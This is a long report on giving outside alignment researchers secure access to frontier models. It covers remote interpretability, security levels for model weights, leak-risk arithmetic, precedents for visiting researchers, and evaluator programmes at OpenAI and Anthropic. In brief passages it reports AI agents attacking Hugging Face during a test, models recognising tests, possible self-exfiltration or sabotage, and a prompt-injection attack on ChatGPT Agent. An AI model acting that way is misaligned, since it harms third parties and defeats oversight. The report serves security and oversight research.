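A researcher writes an experiment in NNsight, a free software package. NNsight turns the experiment into an "intervention graph", which lists the values to read or change and where in the calculation to do so. NDIF runs the graph on a model already loaded on its machines and sends back the results. Many people can share one copy of a model this way, as *NNsight and NDIF* explains, so a university does not need to buy computers that can hold it. The models on offer include Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and users can load others on demand, including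 checkpoints, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*.

This resembles the way physicists use CERN's accelerator, except that all of NDIF's models are open and anyone can register for a free key. NDIF has shown that researchers can do detailed work on a model they do not hold, but it has not had to protect any weights. The NNsight software even lets users read the model's parameters. A frontier project would have to block that and look for indirect ways users could recover the parameters. NDIF's developers see a wider use for it and present it as a middle way between open and closed models, because researchers can change how a model runs "without taking custody" of it.

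Argonne National Laboratory launched another remote service in May 2026. Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) describes it as a way for researchers at the US Department of Energy to use AI models in scientific work. The service is useful to a chemist, but an alignment researcher wants to study the model itself.

AI companies' own programmes mostly let researchers send queries to a model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), a survey of seven developers, found that Anthropic was giving safety researchers free API credit, typically $1,000. OpenAI had a public interface for fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. Anthropic had also given employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit, but that was an arrangement with one person.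 *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders can often only query a model, and that the developer decides what access they get. Some government institutes and specialist evaluators have had deeper access.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs a fund called the Alignment Project. In 2025 it awarded grants of between £50,000 and £1 million, according to AISI, which also offers computing, API credits and advice from its own alignment team. The fund's partners include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and its launch package included £5 million of Amazon cloud credits (Tech.eu, *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI*, 2025). This support helps because a large open-weight model is expensive to run and even more expensive to train. But AISI's list of support doesn't include access to the inside of a closed model, so it allows a grant-holder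 to study an open model in depth but a closed one only from outside.

### Whether open-weight models are good enough

If open-weight models were close enough to the frontier, a project could publish its methods and keep its own model private. Outside researchers could then work on the open models without needing to be vetted.

Open-weight models are close enough in ability to closed ones to make this worth considering. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. The gap was eight points on its index of overall capability, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April, slightly above the 150 GPT-5 scored the previous August. In 2023, an academic complained in an interview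 with Bucknall and Trager that open models struggled to keep track of what x and y stood for. Researchers can now study much more advanced behaviour in a model they have downloaded.

Open-weight models trail the frontier by four months on average, but by longer in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber security, in an October 2026 estimate, and at about seven months for a test that involves reasoning about furniture assembly photographs. AISI found a lag of four to seven months on cyber security, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

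The general figure may also be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the gap would be nearly eight months rather than four. The post adds that the private tests may overstate the gap, because some private testers run open models through outside providers whose versions may perform worse.

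For alignment, though, a similar score is weaker evidence than it looks, because two models can do equally well on a test after very different training, and many alignment failures probably depend on the training. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes a related distinction in its headline. An open model may have faults that a frontier developer has already fixed, and may lack faults that the developer has introduced.

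Some evidence suggests that findings carry over from one model to another. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning caused broad misalignment in every model and every subject the researchers tried. Only 7 to 27 per cent of the internal features they tracked changed, and the same kinds changed in each model. Features linked to sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to get round restrictions grew stronger, while those linked to refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant grew weaker. A researcher who found this pattern in one model would have had a good idea of which features to examine in the others.

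It is less clear that the pattern would hold in a much stronger model. The researchers deliberately caused the fault in each case, which makes it easier to find than one that arises on its own. A stronger model may also be better at recognising tests. Anthropic found signs of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, and these came from the model's activations. An open model that rarely recognises tests would be poorly suited to studying this problem.

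Open weights alone don't show how a failure arises during training, because many developers release only the finished model. Ai2, an American non-profit, argues in *Who gets to understand AI* that researchers also need the data, code and checkpoints, and publishes them for its own models. Researchers can use these to trace a behaviour back through the training of Ai2's models, but not to find out what happened in another developer's training run, which may have used different data and rewards.

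Some frontier systems are never released to outsiders. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased. Other models come with restrictions, and OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations apply for fuller use in cyber security. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, predicts a growing gap between the models a company's employees can use and those available to outside researchers. It argues that outside safety researchers should make equal access one of their main aims, partly so that they can use the best models for safety research.

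An international project would probably restrict its strongest model too. AISI points out that nobody can reverse the release of open weights, so releasing a model with dangerous abilities creates a permanent risk of misuse. It also reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. After such a jump, people deciding whether to use the new model need to know about its faults immediately. They can't wait four months for an open model of similar ability, which would be a different model anyway.

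Open-weight models are therefore good enough for developing many methods, but somebody still has to try those methods on the frontier model. In one arrangement that Casper and colleagues describe, researchers get complete access to a mock version of the model and then submit their code to run on the real one. An open-weight model could serve as the mock version. The project could inspect the code beforehand and check what the results would reveal. This would suit the persona experiment well, now that its steps are known, but it would suit exploratory work much less, because researchers who do not yet know what the fault is have to look at each result before deciding what to try next.

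## What guarding a frontier model demands of the people who use it

A copy of a frontier model's weights works as well as the original, and the model's owner has no way to recall it. By contrast, someone who copied a year of raw data from ATLAS would have an enormous file that few people outside the collaboration could interpret. ATLAS also aims to release a processed, research-ready version of its data, starting about five years after recording it. Even the internal Higgs note that leaked in 2011 caused trouble for only about three weeks.

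The thief also saves nearly all the cost of making the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

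RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Both complicate the case for admitting outside researchers. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and somebody posted them online within about a week. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Each company had given outsiders a copy of its model, which an international project could refuse to do.

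### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting old software to blackmail and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, then defined a security level for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it asks of people |
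|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Hardware security keys, and a log of every sensitive action |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Background checks, and limits on how many people have each kind of access |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | Reliability checks like those for nuclear weapons staff, and no phones near the weights |
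| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works on the system alone |

Level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A project that admitted visiting researchers would therefore need at least level 3. At that level, RAND would let up to 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts how much data comes out, up to 50 work on the weights directly in an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies.

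These limits are judgements, and the experts disagreed about them. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND's limits would be very tight for a project the size of ATLAS, which has about 6,000 active members. However, they don't apply to people who only send the model queries.

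RAND argues that better interfaces can ease the conflict between security and productivity. At level 3, even authorised users could read the weights directly only within the isolated network. An interface that returned one weight at a time would not protect them, because a user could keep calling it until they had them all. RAND notes that much popular interpretability software would not meet its requirements because it gives full access to the weights.

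One of RAND's alternatives would let researchers run any code they liked but limit total output to, for example, 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 10 gigabytes, or 100 megabytes each for 100 researchers. A list of 10,000 activations takes up about 20 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so each researcher could export about 5,000 lists a year. With 1,000 researchers, each could export about 500. They could still analyse as much as they wanted on the server and export only the results, but output would become a scarce shared resource that somebody would have to allocate, like beam time at CERN.

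RAND also suggests a looser quota of one gigabyte a month per researcher, for perhaps 50 accounts. A lone insider would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model. But RAND warns that a copy compressed to four bits per weight can still perform well, and if the original used 16 bits per weight, that copy would be 250 gigabytes. One account would need about 21 years to extract it, while 50 accounts working together would need five months. The quota therefore protects well against one dishonest researcher but poorly against an attacker who controls all the accounts. RAND advises leaving a large margin by treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are.

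### Work on the highest level

In 2024 a RAND report said that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the report's lead author, has since called for an American national effort to reach it.

The most detailed plan so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). It comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The standard is meant to protect against an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but their companies don't necessarily work this way now. Thiergart and colleagues describe some of the requirements as major departures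 from current practice.

Under the draft, the weights would be in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building and part of a larger network with no outside connections. Interpretability research that needs direct access to the weights would take place in an enclave, alongside training and fine-tuning. All code would need testing and a cryptographic signature before it could run there, so researchers could not write and run code interactively, which would seriously hinder exploratory work. The rest of the network would allow faster experiments, but without direct access to the weights.

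The draft also sorts staff into five tiers by what they can access. Everyone would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. From the third tier up, people would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on secondary employment. The fourth tier adds a duty to report travel, and the fifth adds restrictions on what people do after leaving.

Only people in the fifth tier could enter the secure rooms unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be there at all times. Every access point to the network is in one of these rooms, so a researcher in a lower tier could work only while someone from the fifth tier stayed with them. A hundred visiting researchers would require either many escorts or a hundred more people in the fifth tier, which is meant to be the smallest.

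These rules are a poor fit for researchers employed by a home institution. The limits on secondary employment are written for people whose main employer is the project, but a CERN user's main job is elsewhere. The project could approve the home institution as an exception, but a professor with students from a dozen countries would then have to report foreign contacts every day. The restrictions on later work would be even harder to apply, because the researcher would have kept their home job throughout.

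RAND's fourth level also bars third parties from the weights and the protected systems around them. A visiting researcher's university is clearly a third party, but the researcher need not be one. An AI project could bind its visitors with something like CERN's contract of association, but this would help only if the project also vetted and supervised them as closely as its own staff.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough for level 5, even for ordinary employees, and think governments may have to get involved. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, also call for vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. But the experts they consulted did not rank it among the ten most important priorities. Two ways of protecting weights through hardware did make the list, at fourth and eighth place, which suggests that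 these experts had more confidence in hardware than in background checks. (Several of the authors work for a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, as they disclose.)

Nevo's national effort could presumably rely on American clearances, but an international project would need several governments to accept one another's clearances. Otherwise, a researcher might be able to work on the model in one member state but not in another.

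### Weights, methods and findings

A project must protect three kinds of secret: the weights, the methods it used to train them, and what researchers discover about the model. An interface can protect the weights because they are so large. Nobody can memorise a terabyte, and a system that limits output can detect an attempt to extract that much data.

Training methods are much smaller than the weights. RAND points out that a model's architecture could leave "in the mind of an engineer", and that many more people need to know it than need to read the weights. This is one reason its report concentrates on the weights. Other parts of a method can be smaller still. A researcher might remember that a particular data mixture worked well, or that an expensive approach failed after three months, and either fact could save a competitor a lot of money.

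Not all alignment researchers need to know these methods. A researcher can test how a finished model behaves while knowing almost nothing about its training. But finding out how a fault arose during training requires access to the data and reward signals, which reveals what a competitor would most like to know. A project could therefore admit many more behavioural testers than researchers who study training, even if nobody in either group could copy the weights.

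Findings are different because alignment research is of little use if nobody else can apply it. A better test for deception should probably reach every developer quickly, but a reliable way to remove a model's safeguards should stay secret at least until the developer has fixed the weakness. Other papers would be harder to judge. A researcher might be unable to explain a fault without describing the reward signal that caused it, and would have to either write a vague paper or reveal part of the training method.

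A project could handle this by reviewing papers only for specific dangers, such as instructions for misuse or details of training, and publishing the rest. Thiergart and colleagues would allow that, since they want to protect research that could help an adversary build a comparable model, and many alignment findings wouldn't help with that. But their draft doesn't settle how well the buildings should protect methods, as well as weights, from theft.

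A researcher who stayed with their home employer would bring the project's findings and methods back to it, much as a departing employee takes them to the next job, but sooner and more often. After a week at the project, they might spend Monday advising a doctoral student on an open model. Even if they never mentioned a secret training method, they would almost inevitably know from their work at the project which of the student's ideas would fail.

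### How the risk grows with the number of people

Suppose each person with access has an independent probability p of leaking the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one leak among n people is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1 per cent, the results are:

| People with access | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% |
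| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |

If the project had as many people as CERN has users, a leak within a year would be practically certain, but the 0.1 per cent is only an illustration, and nobody has a reliable figure for AI projects. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, write that the risk from human insiders remains hard to understand and manage after decades of effort.

The simple calculation also assumes that leaks are independent. If they have common causes, it overstates the danger of a large group. Suppose that nobody leaks in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a bitter dispute or a foreign recruitment drive raises everyone's probability of leaking to 1 per cent. The average is still 0.1 per cent per person. For 1,000 people, though, the chance of a leak in any one year falls from 63 per cent to 10 per cent, because the leaks are concentrated in the bad year, which has about ten.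 For 50 people it falls only slightly, to 4 per cent.

In other ways it may understate the danger. A foreign intelligence service would look for the person who was most in debt, most resentful or easiest to threaten, and a larger group gives it more people to choose from. RAND adds that recruiters need not reveal whom they work for. They can tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a leak would slow it down, or someone who dislikes secrecy that a leak would serve the public. Many alignment researchers hold strong views about how AI companies behave, which a recruiter could exploit.

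Requiring two people to approve any copying helps a great deal in a small group. If each person has the same 0.1 per cent probability, the chance that at least two are willing to leak in the same year is about 0.12 per cent among 50 people and 26 per cent among 1,000. The true risk should be lower, since the two would have to find each other and both have the necessary access, although a recruiter could introduce them.

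Tiered access reduces the risk of admitting the larger group. If 50 of the 1,000 researchers work directly on the weights and the other 950 use an interface that blocks 99 out of 100 attempts to copy the weights, the chance of a leak in a year is 5.8 per cent, hardly more than with the 50 alone. This is the best argument for admitting many outside researchers, and it depends almost entirely on the interface. If the interface had a flaw that let users reconstruct the weights, all 950 could exploit it, and so could anyone who stole one of their passwords.

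Tiers don't protect a secret that everyone knows. If all 1,000 people had learned the same training method, the chance that at least one of them would reveal it would be back at 63 per cent. In practice it would probably be higher, because people are more likely to reveal a method unintentionally in conversation than to copy a terabyte of weights by accident.

### When another institution pays the researcher

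Suppose the project is in Canada and admits a professor from a French university who comes for one week a month. The Canadian authorities can check her record in Canada, but she has hardly lived there. For information about most of her life, they depend on France, her university and what she tells them. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights, so the university would need to keep cooperating as long as she stayed on the project.

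Her devices would be less of a problem on site. The project could lend her a computer that never left the building, and at higher security levels it would forbid her own devices near the weights. It could not easily monitor her university laptop or her computer at home. RAND notes that the breach of the password company LastPass began with outdated media software on an employee's personal computer. The project could reduce this danger by not letting her connect from home, but then she could do the work only one week in four.

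She would also cross a border twice a month. RAND mentions that American border officers detained Sidd Bikkannavar, an employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, when he returned home to the United States from Chile, and pressured him to let them search his NASA phone. The professor should therefore travel without any project material on her phone or laptop, although this would not protect what she remembers from the project.

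Warning signs are easier to miss when a person has two workplaces. In an American defence study of people convicted of taking information from their employers, someone had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases. The professor's colleagues in France might notice that she had money troubles, while the project's security team might notice that she was downloading more than usual. Neither would be very alarming alone. Thiergart and colleagues want personnel, legal and security staff to combine such information, but her French university would hold some of it, and privacy law might prevent the university from sharing it.

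If she broke the rules, the project could end her access immediately, but only her university could fire her, as at CERN. Losing access would hurt an ambitious researcher. But neither that nor dismissal would deter someone who had already decided to sell the weights, so deterring serious theft depends on the threat of prison.

Which country would prosecute depends on where she was and what the project had agreed. Canada could act if she copied the weights there and was still in the country. If she was already back in France, Canada would need French help, because France does not extradite its own citizens to countries outside the EU. A French court might try her instead, but the project would have to prove what she took without revealing more of its secrets. American export rules could also apply if an American company had supplied some of the project's methods. The United States treats the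 release of controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, even when it happens inside the United States.

A home government could also ask for information openly. A French professor is a civil servant, and a ministry that helped fund her work might expect a briefing on it. CERN can let its users take instructions from a government because its science is public. An AI project would have to forbid everyone from taking such instructions, and get each member state to promise not to ask its citizens to break the rule.

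Some governments would be hard to believe. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Any state could also pressure a researcher's family, and RAND cites the accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. A researcher living in their home country is more exposed to this than one who has moved abroad, although emigrants often leave parents behind.

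Attackers could target the university itself. RAND describes how an attacker can use innocent-looking grants or investments to gain leverage over an organisation, then push it into a collaboration that provides legitimate access. A university short of money could in good faith send a researcher to the project because a sponsor had suggested it. For level 4, RAND recommends vetting a developer's investors, and a project that relied on home institutions would have similar reasons to look at those institutions' funders.

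### Employees leak too

Hiring everyone directly would not rule out spying. Some of the most damaging spies in RAND's examples were employees of governments that had vetted them. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside the American intelligence community for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside the FBI. AI companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as those agencies could.

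Employees also change jobs. An engineer who moves from one AI company to another takes training methods to a direct competitor, while a professor who returns to a university usually has no frontier model to apply them to. A tenured professor also has a secure income and a reputation to lose. A researcher on loan from a rival company is a much greater concern, since their employer could use the methods immediately and might expect the researcher to help.

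A second employer probably increases the risk of a leak, mainly because it splits the information about a person between two institutions and may involve a second government. But the number of people with access could easily matter more. If home-employed researchers were twice as likely to leak as staff, 50 of them would create about the same risk as 100 staff, roughly 10 per cent a year in the simple calculation. A project worried about leaks should consider how many people need access to the weights before it considers who employs them.

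Keeping alignment researchers out also weakens security. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out of the building as an insider threat, but they leave measures specific to it for later versions of their standard. Background checks can't address this threat. The project would need people who can tell whether the model is trying to do either, and some of the best may not want to leave their universities.

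## Researchers who keep their employer while working under security rules

Governments have let people employed elsewhere do restricted work for decades, and AI companies began to do so on a small scale in 2026. The government cases show how a host can vet and pay people who keep another job. The AI cases show how much of an unreleased model a company will let outsiders see.

### Visitors to American national laboratories

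The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and its Office of Science supports 28 user facilities, most of them at those laboratories. The facilities include X-ray sources, particle accelerators and supercomputers. More than 30,000 researchers use them in a typical year, over twice the number of CERN users. The researcher's institution signs a user agreement, and scientists in the field judge the proposal. Researchers whose proposals are accepted get free machine time if they intend to publish. A company that wants to keep its results secret pays the full cost of its time. In either case, the facility doesn't pay the visitor's salary.

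The security rules depend on a person's citizenship as well as their employer. Department of Energy Order 142.3B (January 2021) governs foreign citizens' access to unclassified sites, information and technology. The laboratory must record each visitor in a central database and name a host who is responsible for them. Specialists in security, export control and counterintelligence review the request. People from countries on a "sensitive" list generally also need a check against government records. Citizens of countries the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism need higher-level approval.

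Congress has since gone further for the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. A defence law passed in December 2024 bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the laboratories' non-public areas, starting in April 2025, unless the Secretary of Energy grants a waiver. The law restricts people by citizenship rather than employer, so a Chinese physicist at a French university needs a waiver even though the university is not barred. CERN did roughly the opposite when it excluded Russian institutes but kept Russians who worked elsewhere.

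Supporters of tighter rules point to what visitors and former staff did later. Strider Technologies, which sells intelligence on such risks, reported in 2022 that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, 15 of them as permanent staff, went on to do research in China between 1987 and 2021. Most of these moves were presumably legal, but the count illustrates how little control a laboratory has over how people use their knowledge after they leave.

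The main lesson for an AI project is probably that it couldn't admit outside researchers on the same scale. The laboratories can admit tens of thousands of people because most of them come to use a machine on their own samples or code, and don't need to learn anything secret about how it works. Many alignment researchers would need to learn secret details of how the AI system works.

### Half a job in secret mathematics

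Research fellows at the Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research spend half their time on classified problems for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and half on their own research, which they publish. They have university contracts, usually for three years. GCHQ funds the institute, which it founded with the University of Bristol in 2005 and which has since expanded to other cities.

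The government vets fellows, who need clearance before they can start. Job advertisements have said that British nationals living in Britain will normally qualify, and have asked everyone else to check first. Some have also offered an extra £3,500 a year for the unusual conditions. The institute has only dozens of fellows, and an international project would struggle to copy a vetting system that works best for people who have spent their lives in one country.

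The division of time works because mathematics is a large subject. A fellow can publish on prime numbers in one half of the job and do secret work on codes in the other, and the two may hardly overlap. When they do, secrecy can keep a mathematician from getting credit for a discovery. Clifford Cocks, a GCHQ mathematician, devised in 1973 the encryption method that three academics published a few years later as RSA, and GCHQ did not let him take public credit until 1997. The two halves of an alignment researcher's job would overlap all the time, because the secret work and the open work would both be about why models misbehave.

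The public controversy over Heilbronn has been about ethics rather than leaks. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American and British surveillance in 2013, Tom Leinster, a mathematician at the University of Edinburgh, argued that his colleagues should consider refusing to work for GCHQ. Some alignment researchers would have similar doubts about a frontier project, especially if they thought it was making AI more dangerous.

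### University staff on loan to the US government

In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by another two. A professor on loan can stay on the university's payroll while the agency reimburses the university for some or all of the salary. The university must normally have employed the professor for at least 90 days before the assignment, which makes it harder to hire someone just to lend them out.

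Borrowed staff come under much of the law that applies to federal employees, including criminal rules on conflicts of interest. They generally can't decide matters that affect their own university's finances. If the job involves classified material, the agency arranges a clearance as it would for its own staff. CERN has much less authority over its users, so this law might be a better model for an AI project's contracts.

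The problems have mostly been money and conflicts of interest. The National Science Foundation had 184 full-time staff on such loans in 2012. Its inspector general calculated that they cost about $6.7 million a year more than federal employees would have, or about $36,000 each, largely because their university salaries were higher. The staff on loan also help distribute the foundation's research grants in fields to which they will soon return. Both problems would be worse with an alignment researcher on loan from an AI company, whose salary would be much larger and whose employer would be competing with the project.

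### Equal work and unequal pay at JET

The Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion experiment at Culham in Oxfordshire, had little to keep secret, but its staff spent years in court over who employed them. The European Community set it up in 1978 with the UK Atomic Energy Authority as host. The Authority's staff stayed on its contracts and pay. Staff sent by the other members became temporary employees of the European Commission and earned considerably more, often for similar work in the same teams.

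The British staff sued, but the European Court of Justice rejected their first claims in 1987, in *Ainsworth*, because it thought the host's special position justified the difference. JET then lasted much longer than its founders had planned. In *Altmann and others v Commission* (1996), the Court of First Instance decided this justification no longer held and ruled against the Commission's refusal to recruit the applicants on its own terms. Workers supplied to JET by outside firms also sued, and in 2004 the same court found the Commission liable to compensate them for not offering them temporary posts.

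From 2000 the British authority operated the machine, and physicists from other European laboratories came to do experiments while remaining employees of their home laboratories. CERN's arrangement is similar, and nobody expects the host laboratory to match users' pay to that of its staff. Disputes over pay seem most likely when visitors fill permanent jobs in the host's teams for years. An AI project would be strongly tempted to use visitors that way, since university salaries are far below what AI companies pay.

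### Government testers and unreleased models

Government institutes have tested AI companies' unreleased models since 2024. Their staff remain employed by the state while they study models the companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. That November, the US institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

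The agreements are voluntary, and a company can vary what it offers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one case. The American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built before they attacked the released version. They combined two weaknesses they had found with a way of tricking the AI itself, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

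This work was useful, and a government can vet its own testers without help from a company or university. But finding a security hole in a product does not require knowing how training shaped the model. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has also given private evaluators early checkpoints to test for dangerous abilities and deception. These evaluators bring their own methods but have usually worked from outside the company.

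### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI then let three outsiders into its offices to study what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the terms of their access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research on a contract with METR.

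Under its standard policy, METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The team used about $400,000 worth in six days. Anthropic's usual credit for safety researchers was $1,000 in 2025, so few academics could have done the same analysis.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July, the day the first visit began. Six resembled questions METR had already published for such incidents, including how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and how the company planned to fix the problem. The Decoder reports that METR had said a full investigation should look for the cause in particular training runs and could take weeks or months.

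The team could read about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions. The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning, which AI companies rarely show to outsiders. But the team could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. They also couldn't query the model most involved in the attack, although OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

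OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. The team used its draft reports to point out gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board, including some the team had already seen. Wijk and colleagues say that the return visits greatly improved the report. The team had learned what else it needed only by working on the first batch.

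Three people could not read so much text in six days, so the team gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. These copies made errors and often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. The team saw no sign that the copies lied, but could not rule it out. More time on site, or more people, would have reduced the team's dependence on the model.

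OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the team's private report had over 100. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report.

They also admit they knew that a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say this affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. A CERN user has less reason to worry about this, because the home institution's agreement gives them a place in the experiment even if the management disliked their last paper.

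### Employee-level access at Anthropic

In September 2026, two months after the attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies later signed a White House accord that included independent assessments, but it is also voluntary.

Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic would pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and that an open letter from a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. The objection is reasonable, since an evaluator with a large contract to lose may be slow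 to publish bad news.

METR was a better test of the idea. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

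The exception for architecture makes sense, since no interface can stop visitors from remembering a design. An alignment researcher could do a good deal without seeing the architecture, although some interpretability work would be very difficult.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what was redacted. These terms took some negotiation. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers published because they were worried about their trade secrets.

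Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators. The lowest is for narrow investigations, and evaluators in it need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Similar tiers could suit an international project quite well, because a researcher could start with a small study and move up after both sides had some experience of each other.

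METR had similar experience of its own. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several. METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. The non-public evidence for that review included five passages Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

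METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that speeds up AI research. It thought the survey of how people used the model was too small, and its questions too coarse, to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any outsider. This is only one case, but it suggests that a reviewer can be harshly critical without ending the relationship.

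METR's independence depends on having its own money. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which few university groups could match. It also has to protect what its staff learn. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and later probed its public-facing systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Even so, a visitor's employer may be an easier target than the developer.

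### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It signed agreements with four organisations, each of which has a different task.

| Assessor | What it studies | Time and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records |
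| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and how well OpenAI monitors its models | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Six weeks on site, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, in Goodfire's phrase |

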